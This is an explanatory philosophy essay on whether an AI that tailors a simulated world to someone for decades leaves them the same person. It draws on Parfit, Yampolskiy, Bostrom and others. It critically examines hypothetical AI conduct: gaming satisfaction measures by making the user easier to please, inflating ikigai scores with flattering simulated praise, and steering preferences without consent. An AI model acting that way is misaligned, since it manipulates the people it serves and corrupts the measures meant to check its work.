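# Can an AI optimise a person's experiences and leave them the same person?

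## What does the question ask?

In philosophy, personal identity concerns what makes someone the person they are and what it takes for them to go on existing through change. Well-being concerns what makes a life good for the person who lives it. An AI that arranged someone's experiences for decades would raise questions about both, because it might change the person it was serving. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving everyone a tailored world, which is an environment, usually virtual, that an AI generates and keeps adjusting for one person. A superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would run each world. In an invented case, Ines moves into a tailored world at thirty. She is impatient and funny, close to her sister, halfway through a bad first draft of a novel, and scornful of gardening. Her AI picks the people she meets, the work she does and how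 hard it is, and it keeps track of what she likes. Fifty years later, a woman of eighty lives in the same body. She is serene, gardens all day, finds fiction boring, knows her sister mainly from photographs, and reports that she is very happy.

Someone who asks whether the AI has left Ines the same person might mean several things. They might be asking whether the woman of eighty is Ines, or whether Ines stopped existing along the way. They might assume she is Ines and ask whether she is still the sort of person Ines was. Or they might be asking whether Ines at thirty should look forward to the garden as her own future, with the special concern that people have for themselves. Philosophers discuss this last question as "what matters in survival". The answer may or may not depend on her being the same individual, but Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it does not. The Stanford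 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists these questions separately, describes them as largely independent, and adds that many discussions leave it unclear which one is at stake.

### What the AI could be aiming at

The meaning of "optimise" depends on what the AI is supposed to make as good as possible. Parfit sorts theories of what makes a life go best into three kinds, and each implies a different target for the AI.

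An AI could aim at how Ines's experience feels. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. An AI that followed Bentham would supply long, intense pleasures. But pleasures have little in common as sensations. Parfit compares slaking an intense thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no distinctive quality that they share, except that people want them while they are having them. This leads him to a view he calls Preference-Hedonism, on which one experience is better than another for someone if she prefers it. He takes an example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this view, an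 AI that measured Freud's pain and secretly dosed him would have made his life worse, even though only his experience was at issue.

The AI could aim instead at preference satisfaction, which means that what Ines wants comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied or ever finds out. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger later does, but they never meet again and Parfit never learns of it. If every fulfilled desire counted towards well-being, the recovery would make Parfit's own life go better, which he thinks implausible. So he considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life. This version still counts events that never affect the person's experience. Suppose a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and they deceive him so well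 that he never suspects. On the Success Theory this is bad for him, but a Preference-Hedonist would have no objection, because the deceived man's state of mind is the same either way.

This matters a good deal in a tailored world, because many of the wants Ines brings with her are about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a would-be author who wants to write a great novel, which is different from wanting the experience of writing one. A virtual environment does not rule that out, since a book Ines writes at a virtual desk is still a book she has written. But if she also wants it to move strangers, and the AI generates strangers who feel nothing, she has not got what she wanted, even if they praise the book.

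The remaining target is a life that is good by some standard independent of pleasure and desire. Defenders of objective lists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Critics usually object that this is elitist, because it says people benefit from things they neither enjoy nor asked for. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. For an AI to use a pure list, somebody has to write it, and Ines may disagree with what they include.

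Most of the time the three targets agree. Lunch with a friend is pleasant, Ines wants it, and friendship is on most lists. They come apart in a case like the following. Ines is forty, she has quarrelled with her sister, and the AI can arrange the coming year in one of three ways:

- It can convince her that she has finished the novel, with a manuscript it wrote itself and a long glow of triumph.
- It can leave her to write the book, which is what she wants and which will be mostly tedious.
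- It can steer her into making peace with her sister, which she does not want and would not much enjoy.

A follower of Bentham would pick the year that feels best, a desire theorist the tedious year at the desk, and someone whose list of goods ranks a close bond above a finished book the year with the sister. More data about Ines would not settle the disagreement, because they differ over what to do with the data. Each year would also make Ines a rather different woman, so the choice of target already affects who she becomes.

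### Two ways of staying the same

Numerical identity is being one and the same individual at two times, however much that individual has changed. Parfit explains it with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If he paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is the same ball. Everyday talk about people mixes up this kind of sameness with similarity, without much harm. Someone who says "After his accident, he is no longer the same person" means that the same man's character has changed. Likewise, a man may expect marriage to make him a different person without expecting to cease to exist.

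Narrative identity, which the accident damaged, consists of the values, traits, memories and life story that make someone the particular person they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses much the same thing under the name of the "characterization" question, and Schechtman (2011), in *Personal identity*, describes a family of views on which the unity of a person's life just is the unity of a narrative. People can be wrong about their own narrative identity. For example, a man convinced that he is Napoleon may describe himself mainly as an emperor, though he has never been one. What Ines would tell an interviewer about herself is therefore good but fallible evidence of her narrative identity.

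A person can keep her numerical identity but lose her narrative identity. In the Encyclopedia's example, a woman called Baffles loses much of her memory and changes dramatically in character. We can ask whether she is still the person she was, and the answer may well be no, but the question only makes sense if Baffles still exists and is the one who has changed. The woman in the garden looks like a similar case, at least to anyone who thinks a person lasts as long as her living body does. On another view, which Parfit points out, certain kinds of psychological change are enough to end one person and leave someone else in their place.

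Whether numerical or narrative identity has failed makes a practical difference. According to a survey of the moral psychology of personal identity, also called *Personal Identity*, compensation for a burden seems apt only if the person who receives it is the one who bore the burden, and a future retiree has a claim on my savings only if I will be that retiree. Suppose Ines accepts ten dull years in exchange for forty splendid ones. If numerical identity fails in between, one woman lives through the dull years and a different woman gets the splendid ones. If only narrative identity fails, Ines does get the splendid years, though she may no longer care about what she wanted from them.

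### Connectedness and continuity

Narrative identity is hard to measure, and a yes-or-no answer about numerical identity doesn't show how much of Ines is left. Parfit's two relations are more useful for tracking change over fifty years. One of them, psychological connectedness, consists of direct psychological links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, because a person today may have thousands of such links to themselves yesterday, or only one.

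Parfit counts someone as strongly connected from one day to the next if they keep at least half the number of direct links that join one day to the next in almost any real person's life. He concedes that nobody can define precisely how much connection is enough, but suggests that at least half clearly would be. Because this threshold only counts links, remembering where the teapot is counts as much as remembering that one has a sister, though the two are surely not equal for Ines.

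Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) used memory to distinguish continuity from connectedness in an earlier essay. If I cannot remember some day long ago, no memory connects me directly to myself on that day. There may still be continuity of memory, if on every day in between I remembered the day before. In the book, Parfit compares the links to the strands in a rope, which can hold together even if no strand runs its whole length.

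Some invented numbers show how the two relations separate. Say that 1,000 direct links join one day to the next in nearly every actual life, so that the threshold is 500. Say also that a tenth of the links to any given day lapse with each year that passes, while Ines forms new ones to replace them. The links that still join her directly to herself t years earlier then number

1,000 × 0.9^t.

From thirty to thirty-five that leaves about 590 links, which is strong connectedness. From thirty-five to forty it is again about 590. But from thirty to forty it is only about 349, which falls short. Strong connectedness is therefore not transitive: it can hold between a first time and a second, and between the second and a third, without holding between the first and the third. By eighty about 5 links in the 1,000 remain. Yet between any day and the next Ines keeps more than 999, so the chain never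 comes near to breaking and she is psychologically continuous with her younger self throughout. (Real memories of a day fade much faster than this at first, which only strengthens the point.)

Identity is transitive, so if the student who paid a library fine is the lawyer, and the lawyer is the old woman who has forgotten her whole youth, then the student is the old woman. Strong connectedness is not transitive, so Parfit concludes that personal identity cannot consist in it. A defender of a psychological account can appeal instead to continuity, which is transitive. The Psychological Criterion, as Parfit states it, also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause and that it not branch, as it would if two later people both continued from one earlier person.

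The condition about causes could be hard to apply to tailored worlds. The narrowest version of the criterion requires the continuity to have its normal cause. A person's character can then change radically and still be continuous if the person brought the change about deliberately, or if it came with age or in response to experience. Radical and unwanted change from direct tampering with the brain would break the continuity. Ines's AI works only through her experiences, which sounds like a normal cause, but the AI selected every one of them.

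Slow change also makes it hard to say when anything went wrong. Parfit imagines a surgeon operating on him with many switches, each of which would replace a few of his own memories and character traits with Napoleon's. Parfit plainly survives if the surgeon flips only a few, but if the surgeon flips them all at once, the resulting person has no psychological connection to him. It is very hard to believe that any one extra switch makes the difference between his living and his dying. One response is that in the middle cases the question "will that be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows exactly which memories and traits will carry over. Parfit's surgeon makes all the changes in a single operation, whereas an AI with fifty years could spread them so thinly that the person stayed psychologically connected to who they were the day before. Ines might go to bed each night with no complaint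 about that day's adjustment.

### Where the two aims pull apart

If the AI took Ines's preferences at thirty as fixed and fitted her world to them perfectly, much about her would stay the same. If only one link in a hundred lapsed each year, instead of one in ten, about 605 of the original 1,000 would survive to eighty, and she would still be strongly connected to her thirty-year-old self. That may not be good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he prefers, yet his life might have gone better outside. Ines at thirty scorns gardening, so an AI that held her to that preference would never have shown her a garden. People grow partly by coming to want new things, and an AI that fits their world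 perfectly to their old wants gives them little occasion to do so.

Suppose instead that the AI adapts to her preferences as they change. She can then grow, but nothing in this process brings her back towards the preferences she started with. After fifty years she may be content but have little in common with the woman who signed up. The problem is worse if the AI's own choices cause some of the changes, because it is then partly optimising for preferences it helped create.

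The question is whether an AI *can* do this, so one workable way of doing it is enough for a yes. Someone who answers yes would have to name the target (feeling, satisfied preferences, or an independent good) and describe fifty years that score well by it. The woman at the end of those years would have to be numerically identical to Ines. She would also need to have kept enough of her narrative identity, with "enough" explained, while still having had room to grow.

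Someone who answers no has to show that close and lasting fit itself turns a person into somebody else, whichever target the AI pursues and however cautiously it is built. One careless AI that did this to Ines would not be enough. They also have to find a loss in Ines's fifty years that ordinary life would not have caused anyway. Parfit observes that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, and he takes this to be the ordinary condition of adults. Marriage, work, illness and luck change anyone a good deal between thirty and eighty.

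## What would such an AI do?

How much a close fit changes someone depends on what the AI may do to achieve it. Yampolskiy is fairly specific about this, although he designed the individual simulated universe to address a different problem, that people want incompatible things. He argues that anyone building an AI to serve all of humanity has to learn what each person values, merge those values in a way everyone can accept, and encode the result in a machine. He thinks the merger is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests.

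He cites voting theory in support, and an example shows how a merger can fail even among three reasonable people. Suppose Ines, her sister and a neighbour must share one world, and the AI can set it on a coast, in a city or in the mountains. Ines prefers the coast, then the city, then the mountains. Her sister prefers the city, then the mountains, then the coast. The neighbour prefers the mountains, then the coast, then the city. Two of the three prefer the coast to the city, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the coast. Whatever the AI picks, a majority would prefer another option.

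Yampolskiy would give each person a separate universe, because the difficulty goes away if nobody has to share. These universes need not be pleasant. A user could be a king or a slave, and the dangers could grow with the user's competence, like the levels of a well-designed video game. So Ines's AI could leave her alone with her bad first draft, if that is what she wants. He also considers separate universes safer, because an AI that failed would ruin only one simulation. He republished the paper in 2022 as *Metaverse*, with an almost identical abstract.

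The conflicts return when someone wants another real person in their world. If Ines wants to live with her real sister, the two of them have to agree on what their world should be like. Yampolskiy allows people to share a world if they accept a common set of values, and he recommends giving them a "divorce" option. He concedes that a shared world will fit each of them less well than one in which everyone else is simulated.

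### What the proposal takes for granted

Yampolskiy assumes that someone will have worked out how to learn what a person values. He mentions some possible methods, such as inferring people's values from their behaviour, scanning their brains or studying their literature, but leaves open which might work. The assumption is a large one for a single user over fifty years. Ines's AI still has to merge her earlier values with her later ones, even if she has a universe of her own.

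The AI is meant to keep adjusting Ines's world to her personal extrapolated volition, which is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. Yampolskiy adapts this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for humanity as a whole. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could work out what a person would want under those conditions, and Yampolskiy gives no procedure for it. Elsewhere he writes as though the AI should follow ordinary wishes, saying that the universe can be whatever the user truly wishes, even a string of temporary fantasies. These two aims can differ, since Ines at thirty wants no garden, but if the AI judged that a better-informed Ines would love gardening, her extrapolated volition would give it a reason to lead her to one.

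Yampolskiy proposes a Universal Turing Test for realism, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A user tries to work out whether their surroundings are synthetic, and those surroundings may include a whole universe and everybody in it. The other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. Once users consistently fail to tell the difference, simulation has reached what he calls hyperreality. He thinks a simulated world might even stand up to finer measurement than the real one and look more believable. The test would show whether Ines can tell that her world is simulated, but not whether the readers of her novel feel anything.

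### Features that act on the user

Most of the proposal concerns the world around the user, but Yampolskiy also suggests several changes to the user, or to the user's history:

- Users would probably do better to "forget" that their world is simulated. Some technological means would bring this about, to protect them from solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real.
- Users who exist as software (emulations of a human mind, running on a computer) could go back to earlier states of their memory. They would also be easier to modify, upgrade and back up.
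- An "undo button" would cancel actions or experiences that a user regretted.
- Operators could copy an emulated person at different ages and give each copy a simulation of its own, which multiplies the experiences open to people derived from that individual.
- Users could visit other people's universes, perhaps as other characters, and pick up new values there. Their own universe would then adapt to the new values.

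Yampolskiy lists these as conveniences, but they are hard to combine. Ines can't press an undo button she doesn't know about, and she won't know about it if she has forgotten that her world is simulated. The AI must either wake her up and ask, which defeats the purpose of forgetting, or decide for her which experiences she would rather not have had. The same problem applies to the "divorce". The more completely she has forgotten, the more control the AI has over her past.

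The last item on the list is the most ordinary, because people have always picked up values from the company they keep, but it can also change a person the most. For example, Ines visits a gardener's universe and comes home wanting a garden. Her AI gives her one, along with neighbours who talk about soil. After a few years, she is ready to visit a universe that she would never have visited at thirty.

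Yampolskiy says that biological users, who keep their living bodies while robots look after them, "are likely to have stronger identity continuity" than emulations. He supports this only with a reference. It might be true because nobody can load last year's state into a living brain or run the same brain in three places. Whether a person survives such resets and copying depends on the theory of identity. But a living body protects Ines only from the items that need software. Yampolskiy recommends forgetting for both kinds of user, and either kind could acquire new values.

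Another passage in the paper, about wording wishes, shows how easily people can overlook values. Yampolskiy suggests that users may have to say exactly what they want while the AI is still imperfect, and he quotes a long request for immortality from the now defunct Open-Source Wish Project. Its drafters specified how fast injuries should heal and how many days of illness per year were tolerable. They asked for a body containing the wisher's current mental state and for every memory to survive each rejuvenation, but they didn't ask for the wisher's character or values to last.

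The AI also needs to know how well it is doing. Yampolskiy suggests asking users while they are inside the simulation, showing them recordings of themselves from outside, letting them compare other simulations, and collecting reviews from other conscious beings. He admits that these measures are hard to design and easy to abuse. An AI can raise its score by improving the world or by making the user easier to please. Yampolskiy deals with the second possibility by assuming a well-aligned AI that "will not attempt to directly hack the agent".

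Whether the AI breaks the rule depends largely on what "directly" means. Altering Ines's brain to make her like gardening would clearly break it. If the AI instead moved a charming gardener in next door and waited ten years, it is much less clear that this would break the rule. All the suggested ratings would also come from people at the time, after the user has already changed. Someone could in principle ask a copy of Ines, stored when she was thirty, what she thinks of the garden, but Yampolskiy suggests copies as a way to have more experiences and doesn't consider using them as judges.

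### The ikigai universe

A later proposal fills in more of the machinery. Ziesche and Yampolskiy, in *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, start from the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, a reason or purpose to live. They distinguish the activities that give someone a purpose from the feeling of a life worth living that those activities produce. They fear that AI will take over many of the activities, including creative work, and that people who lived for them will have nothing to get up for. Their remedy is to have AI invent new ones in virtual worlds. Put together, the system they describe runs as a loop:

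1. A survey asks the person about their interests and likings.
2. The AI matches the answers with activities, using patterns from many other people, much as a dating app or an online shop does.
3. It generates a virtual world around the activity. A doctor might treat simulated patients, a teacher might have simulated pupils, and someone who loves languages might get a newly invented one to learn.
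4. It measures the resulting feeling. The authors point to a nine-item questionnaire called ikigai-9, and expect the AI to find further measures in the data it records.
5. It adjusts the world in the light of the person's behaviour there, and goes on doing so until the activity brings "perfect bliss".
6. All the while, simulated characters praise the person, in whatever amount the AI finds most satisfying.

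The paper illustrates the adjusting step with a person who begins by exploring simulated parts of the Earth, moves on to other planets, and ends up exploring fantasy worlds. This person might be discovering what they had wanted all along, or they might be undergoing a preference shift, in which the system that serves a person's wants also changes those wants. The behavioural record alone wouldn't show which had happened, because each adjustment responds to behaviour in a world that the AI built.

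The questionnaire would not either. Six of its nine statements are about the person's own state of mind: being often happy, having a rich and fulfilled mental life, having room in one's mind, being interested in many things, wanting to develop oneself, and wanting to learn or start something new. The other three are about other people: believing that one has an impact on someone, feeling that one contributes to someone or to society, and thinking that someone or something needs one. Ines at eighty could agree with all nine, and so could a woman who had never had anything in common with her, because no item covers earlier commitments or whether the respondent has kept them.

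Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose that simulated characters give the feedback for those last three items. The AI could then easily inflate the person's score, because the items measure what the person believes, and well-judged praise can produce the belief whether or not it is true. If the characters feel nothing, Ines contributes to nobody by teaching them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that nobody may harm characters who do have feelings, and in that case it matters how the AI treats a classroom of pupils it created to be grateful.

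The authors insist that none of this is wireheading, which they describe as hacking the reward system to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. They count something as wireheading only if the person gets the feeling without carrying out the activity. In an extension of their idea, a brain-machine interface might one day control feelings directly, so that the system could reward an activity with a burst of sensory pleasure. They hold that this would not be wireheading either, because the person would still have to carry out the activity.

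Requiring an activity can't be enough, because pressing a lever for each jolt of pleasure is an activity too. A better test is to vary the activity and the interface separately. We could switch the interface off while Ines keeps writing her novel, and see whether she still finds the writing worth doing. We could then switch it back on, have her sort buttons instead of writing, and see whether she feels just as good. If the pleasure goes when the interface is off and stays when she sorts buttons, the interface is producing the feeling and the activity only triggers it.

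The basic proposal, without the interface, does better by this standard, since a doctor who treats simulated patients presumably enjoys the doctoring. The praise does worse, because simulated characters could admire sorted buttons just as warmly. The interface would also give the AI a very simple way to change what Ines wants. People tend to go back to what has given them pleasure, so an AI that rewarded every hour she spent in the garden and none she spent at the desk could probably turn her into a gardener, even though she would have carried out every activity herself.

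Ziesche and Yampolskiy's proposal differs from the individual simulated universe in two further ways. People would balance online and offline life, partly for the sake of exercise and sleep, and would choose their activities from a dashboard. A person who logs off at six and has dinner with her sister is much less likely to drift unnoticed, because her sister would see the change. Ziesche and Yampolskiy also expect many people to find the idea dystopian at first, and reply that people were sceptical of earlier technologies and then adjusted. That reply relies on the approval of people whom the technology has already helped to shape.

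### A malleable human nature

In both proposals the AI mainly changes the user's surroundings. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a future in which technology can change the user just as easily. In this future, superintelligence has arrived safely, nobody needs human effort for practical purposes (which he calls a "post-instrumental" condition), and human nature "becomes fully malleable". He asks what would give life meaning if people could have, and be, nearly anything, but doesn't propose tailored worlds.

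Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also called *Deep Utopia*, describes a future in which AI-directed brain editing gives people knowledge and skills without study, and tiny robots exercise their bodies while they sleep. According to another review, Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, people in this future could alter their emotions, mental abilities and desires with a thought or a pill.

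The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses people who spend their very long lives appreciating art. Technicians could give them the refinement of a great critic. If they ran out of art to appreciate, Bostrom suggests, they could slightly change their standards of what is interesting. This matters for a tailored world because they would be changing themselves to suit the art. An AI with this power could make Ines a gardener without fifty years and a charming neighbour. If she found gardening dull, it could change her standards so that gardening interested her.

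Bostrom recognises that improving people could change who they are. In an interview with The Creative Process, given while he headed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he asks which flaws a person would want to keep "because it's part of what makes you, you". Fixing a bad knee or poor eyesight seems clearly attractive, but someone who keeps making such improvements eventually becomes "some sort of idealized ethereal being", perhaps no longer human. He allows that this may be a desirable outcome, but doubts that people should rush towards it and suggests moving more slowly. That would give people time to object, though they would judge each step by standards that earlier steps had already changed.

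In a later interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives a reason to think that a person could change a great deal without any editing. He compares practical necessities, such as earning the rent or brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People's goals and self-image also depend on their present circumstances, so a future too different from the present can look like somebody else's life. Ines's impatience may come partly from rent, deadlines and a sister who rings at bad moments. If all of those went away, the impatience might fade by itself, without anyone altering her brain or trying to change her.

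Part of Bostrom's answer is what he calls artificial purpose. People can set themselves goals and limit the means they may use to reach them, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. An AI could supply Ines with any number of such projects. But Bostrom thinks most purposes that don't have to be invented this way would come from other people and shared traditions. If Ines cares about a friend who wants her to do something herself, she has a reason to do it that no machine can satisfy for her. In a universe of simulated people, she has no such friends unless some of them have minds of their own.

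Bostrom may also overestimate how far technology can change the world to suit people's wishes. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom discusses but underplays two limits: only one person can come first in a contest, and nobody can control other people without a despot's power over them. Schwitzgebel adds that any lineage of AIs or people that kept reproducing would eventually compete with everyone else for finite resources.

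Tailored worlds can get round the limit on contests only when people's desires don't depend on how they compare with people in other worlds. In the interview Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If each has his own universe, each can have the biggest yacht in it. But if each wants a bigger yacht than the other man's, at least one of them hasn't got what he wants, however satisfied he feels. Resources also remain limited, because every simulated universe has to run on a physical machine. Yampolskiy leaves the allocation of those resources as an open problem and advises against evolutionary competition between universes.

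### How far existing systems go

Parts of such a system already exist as products. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so it could draw on all of a user's past conversations. This gives it a running record of the user's tastes and troubles without a survey. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a written description. A user can move around in that world in real time and change it with further instructions. At the time, a world stayed consistent for a few minutes.

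Meta has stated the broadest aim. In a July 2025 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Such an AI would know its user deeply and help them reach their goals, have adventures and grow into the person they aspire to be. The last of these aims is close to one part of personal extrapolated volition, being more the person one wishes to be.

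## Would the person in a tailored world still be the same person?

Yampolskiy's proposal gives Ines two ways into her tailored world. She can keep her living body and spend her days in virtual reality, or technicians can scan her brain, destroying it in the process, and run an emulation of it on a computer. Suppose that both routes lead to the same fifty years as a contented gardener, and that the emulated gardener is conscious. She still might not be Ines. Turner and Schneider (2020) point out in *Could You Merge With AI?* that consciousness might survive an upload when the person does not.

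### The living body and the emulation

On the biological approach (animalism), a human being is an organism and exists for as long as it is alive. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) favours this approach and accepts that it covers early fetuses and people in a permanent vegetative state. If he is right, the living Ines keeps her numerical identity whatever the AI does to her tastes. It also follows that the Ines who was emulated died in the scanner, and that the emulation in the garden is someone new.

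Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tries to make bodily theories less persuasive with a story about aliens who can see the future. They warn you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and dull your mind. They can't prevent it, but they can build a replica of you with healthy arteries if you agree that only one of the two bodies will survive. Most people Walker has asked would keep the replica. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, and concludes that memories, personality, beliefs and desires matter more to survival than the body does.

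This was an informal poll, and another of Walker's polls went the other way. Most of his students and friends would refuse to enter Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. Walker attributes this to fear of the unknown. He thinks that if we discovered aliens had been replacing everyone's body each night for years, hardly anyone would decide that they had been born that morning and had no children to look after. He is probably right, but people would behave that way whether or not they had survived the night.

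Psychological theorists disagree about what has to continue. DeGrazia distinguishes those who require links between particular mental contents, such as memories and intentions, from those who require only that basic capacities last, such as the capacity to reason or simply to be conscious. The living Ines meets both requirements, since her mental contents and capacities carry over almost completely from one day to the next. The emulated Ines meets them too, unless the theorist also requires continuity to have its normal cause, which would rule out a scanner.

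Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, argues that an upload would not be the original person, even if it copied the mental pattern perfectly. Suppose the scanner had left Ines's brain unharmed. She would get up and go home, and the emulation on the computer would plainly be someone else. But whether another creature lives or dies can't change who the emulation is, so it is also someone else when the scanner destroys the brain.

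Many psychological theorists would reject the middle step. Their criterion rules out branching, so the emulation can be Ines only if the original brain is gone. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, calls this dependence on outside facts counterintuitive, and it is a real problem for their view. Schneider's alternative has a problem too, because it implies that Ines dies even if every memory, plan and habit continues without a gap.

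Turner and Schneider describe the view of Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, who think that a person persists only if she has both psychological connections and a story that puts her life in order and picks out its most important parts. This is a theory of numerical identity, so it goes further than the claim that a life story helps to make someone the particular person she is. On this theory, whether Ines still puts her own story together matters more than whether she runs on neurons or silicon.

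Turner and Schneider test the theory on lifelogs, devices that record a person's experiences from her own point of view. One of them, SenseCam, is a small camera worn round the neck that takes pictures at intervals. The pictures are then edited into a sequence with a narrative structure. Such a device could strengthen psychological continuity by bringing back memories that the wearer would have lost. But if the theory requires her to interpret her experiences herself, the device might weaken her narrative by turning it from autobiography into biography. Turner and Schneider leave the question open, since one could also hold that it doesn't matter who composed the story as long as she can tell it. Ines's AI goes well beyond a lifelog, because it stages the events and can supply the companions who tell her what those events meant.

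The remaining view is that identity is a further fact, beyond the facts about a person's body and psychology. Defenders have usually explained it by an indivisible soul. Identity is then all or nothing, and Weir notes that the view sets no limit on the changes a person could in principle survive. The emulated gardener might be Ines or a newcomer with Ines's memories, and nobody, including the gardener, could tell which. Keeping the living body is the safer choice, simply because it departs least from ordinary life. Bostrom and others have suggested that a superintelligent AI could tell us which procedures preserve identity. Weir replies that extra computing power wouldn't help, because on this view the physical and psychological facts don't settle who someone is.

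### Forgetting, resetting, copying and rewriting

The same theories apply to changes the AI might make once Ines is inside. The table assumes she has survived entry, in whichever form each theory allows.

| Change | Biological approach | Psychological continuity | Narrative theory | Further fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She forgets that her world is simulated | Same person | Almost certainly the same | Doubtful | Probably the same, but nobody can check |
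| She goes back to last year's memories | Same person, if her living brain is altered | Depends on the method | Same person if her story still holds together | Nobody can check |
| Someone copies her | Only the living original is Ines | Neither is, if continuity must not branch | Both have the same story up to the copying | At most one is Ines, and nobody can tell which |
| The AI rewrites one trait | Same person | Same person | Same person if she can fit the change into her story | Probably the same, but nobody can check |

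To make Ines's forgetting last, technicians would have to remove more than a single belief. They would also have to remove her memory of deciding to enter, her goodbye to her sister, and every later occasion on which she thought about either. Schneider considers similar cases and says that, on a pattern theory, erasing someone's childhood clearly removes something essential, while deleting a few bad chess habits may be harmless. She places the erasure of a failed relationship between these, where the answer is unclear, and Ines's forgetting is probably about that size. A theorist who requires only basic capacities would not worry, since DeGrazia observes that these could survive complete amnesia. A narrative theorist has more reason to worry, because Ines's life story might still be coherent but would leave out the decision that explains everything after it.

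A reset could work in two ways. Technicians might delete the past year from the emulation while it is running. On the invented figures used earlier, about a tenth of Ines's links are less than a year old, so around 900 in 1,000 would remain. That is far above Parfit's threshold, so yesterday's Ines carries on with a gap in her memory. Or the technicians might shut the emulation down and load a file saved a year ago. Psychological continuity requires causal dependence as well as similarity, and nothing in that file depends on anything Ines did or thought after it was saved. The woman who wakes up therefore continues last year's Ines, and yesterday's Ines has no successor.

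Both women would wake with the same memories and give the same account of themselves. But if Ines pressed Yampolskiy's undo button to get rid of a bad year and was restored from a saved file, she might be ending her own life in favour of an earlier version. Walker writes that if a piano falls on your robot body, you load the backup into a new one, and what used to be certain death becomes a small inconvenience. This is more convincing if the backup was made last night. Walker himself would rather have a complete copy of a Shakespeare play than the author's manuscript with the last two pages missing, and an Ines restored from an old file would be incomplete in the same way, because she would lack the year since it was saved.

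Walker discusses copies of people using a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. The word "the" may occur twenty times on a page, but it is still one English word. Peirce called the occurrences tokens and the word itself a type. Walker suggests that people also come as types and tokens. If technicians copy Ines, two tokens of the Ines type exist in different places. The original has the better claim to be her, because she is the same token as well as the same type. If the original dies, something important, the type, still survives in the copy.

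Weir explains that theories of this kind have a problem because two copies soon differ, and a single individual can't differ from herself. Calling both copies Ines treats a person as a type that can have many instances, like a novel, but a novel can't have feelings, as a person can. Treating Ines as a type also does little to explain how she could remain the same person over fifty years. Walker grants that copies become psychologically distinguishable almost as soon as they leave the room, and the gardener at eighty differs from Ines at thirty far more than two fresh copies differ from each other.

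Changing a person's trait is the easiest case for numerical identity. The bioethicist Walter Glannon had claimed that gene therapy affecting a person's mental life could alter their identity. DeGrazia replies that the person would remember life before the treatment and keep most of their intentions and attitudes, so they would be the same individual on every serious theory. Their narrative identity would change, but he sees nothing wrong with that in itself and finds no good reason to treat personality or intelligence as untouchable. One of his examples is Chris, an anxious man who wants an antidepressant to make him more outgoing.

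But Chris chose the change, and DeGrazia's defence depends on that kind of free consent. If Ines's AI made her fond of compost without asking her, because it thought she would be happier, she would still be Ines, but DeGrazia's defence doesn't show that she would be wrong to object. He also considers traits one at a time. If the AI rewrote a new one every month, the changes would add up, as they do when Parfit's surgeon flips one switch after another.

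### When every companion is simulated

All these theories locate identity within the person. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) argues that identity also depends in large part on other people. Its main example is the succession of the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists regard each Dalai Lama as the reincarnation of the last. The present one, the fourteenth, was born in 1935, and a search party recognised him two years later as the reincarnation of the thirteenth.

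People searching for a dead man's successor may follow a letter he left, and they look for a child who can pick out his possessions and recognise people who were close to him. His disciples then raise the child in the role and pass on memories of the earlier life.

Bamford and Danaher distinguish two ways in which society makes something what it is. People make wristwatches, but a wristwatch would still be a wristwatch if their society collapsed, whereas a prime minister stops being prime minister once nobody recognises the office. They think a person's own sense of who he is resembles the wristwatch, because other people mostly cause it, while his identity in the eyes of others resembles the office, because it lasts only as long as they believe in it.

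They don't discuss simulated companions, but the distinction suggests that if Ines's companions feel and believe nothing, nobody in her world sustains her identity the way a community sustains a prime minister's. Outside, her real sister still remembers her as an impatient novelist, and that version of Ines may keep changing as other people talk about her, just as the reputations of the dead do.

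Simulated companions could still shape Ines's sense of who she is, since reminders work whether or not the speaker has a mind. Bamford and Danaher describe two men with severe amnesia. People around Scott Bolzan helped him resume his old identity, while Benjaman Kyle had nobody who knew him and had to build a new one. Ines would have many helpers, but the AI would decide which past they helped her recover. If all her neighbours said she had always loved gardens, she might come to remember it that way too.

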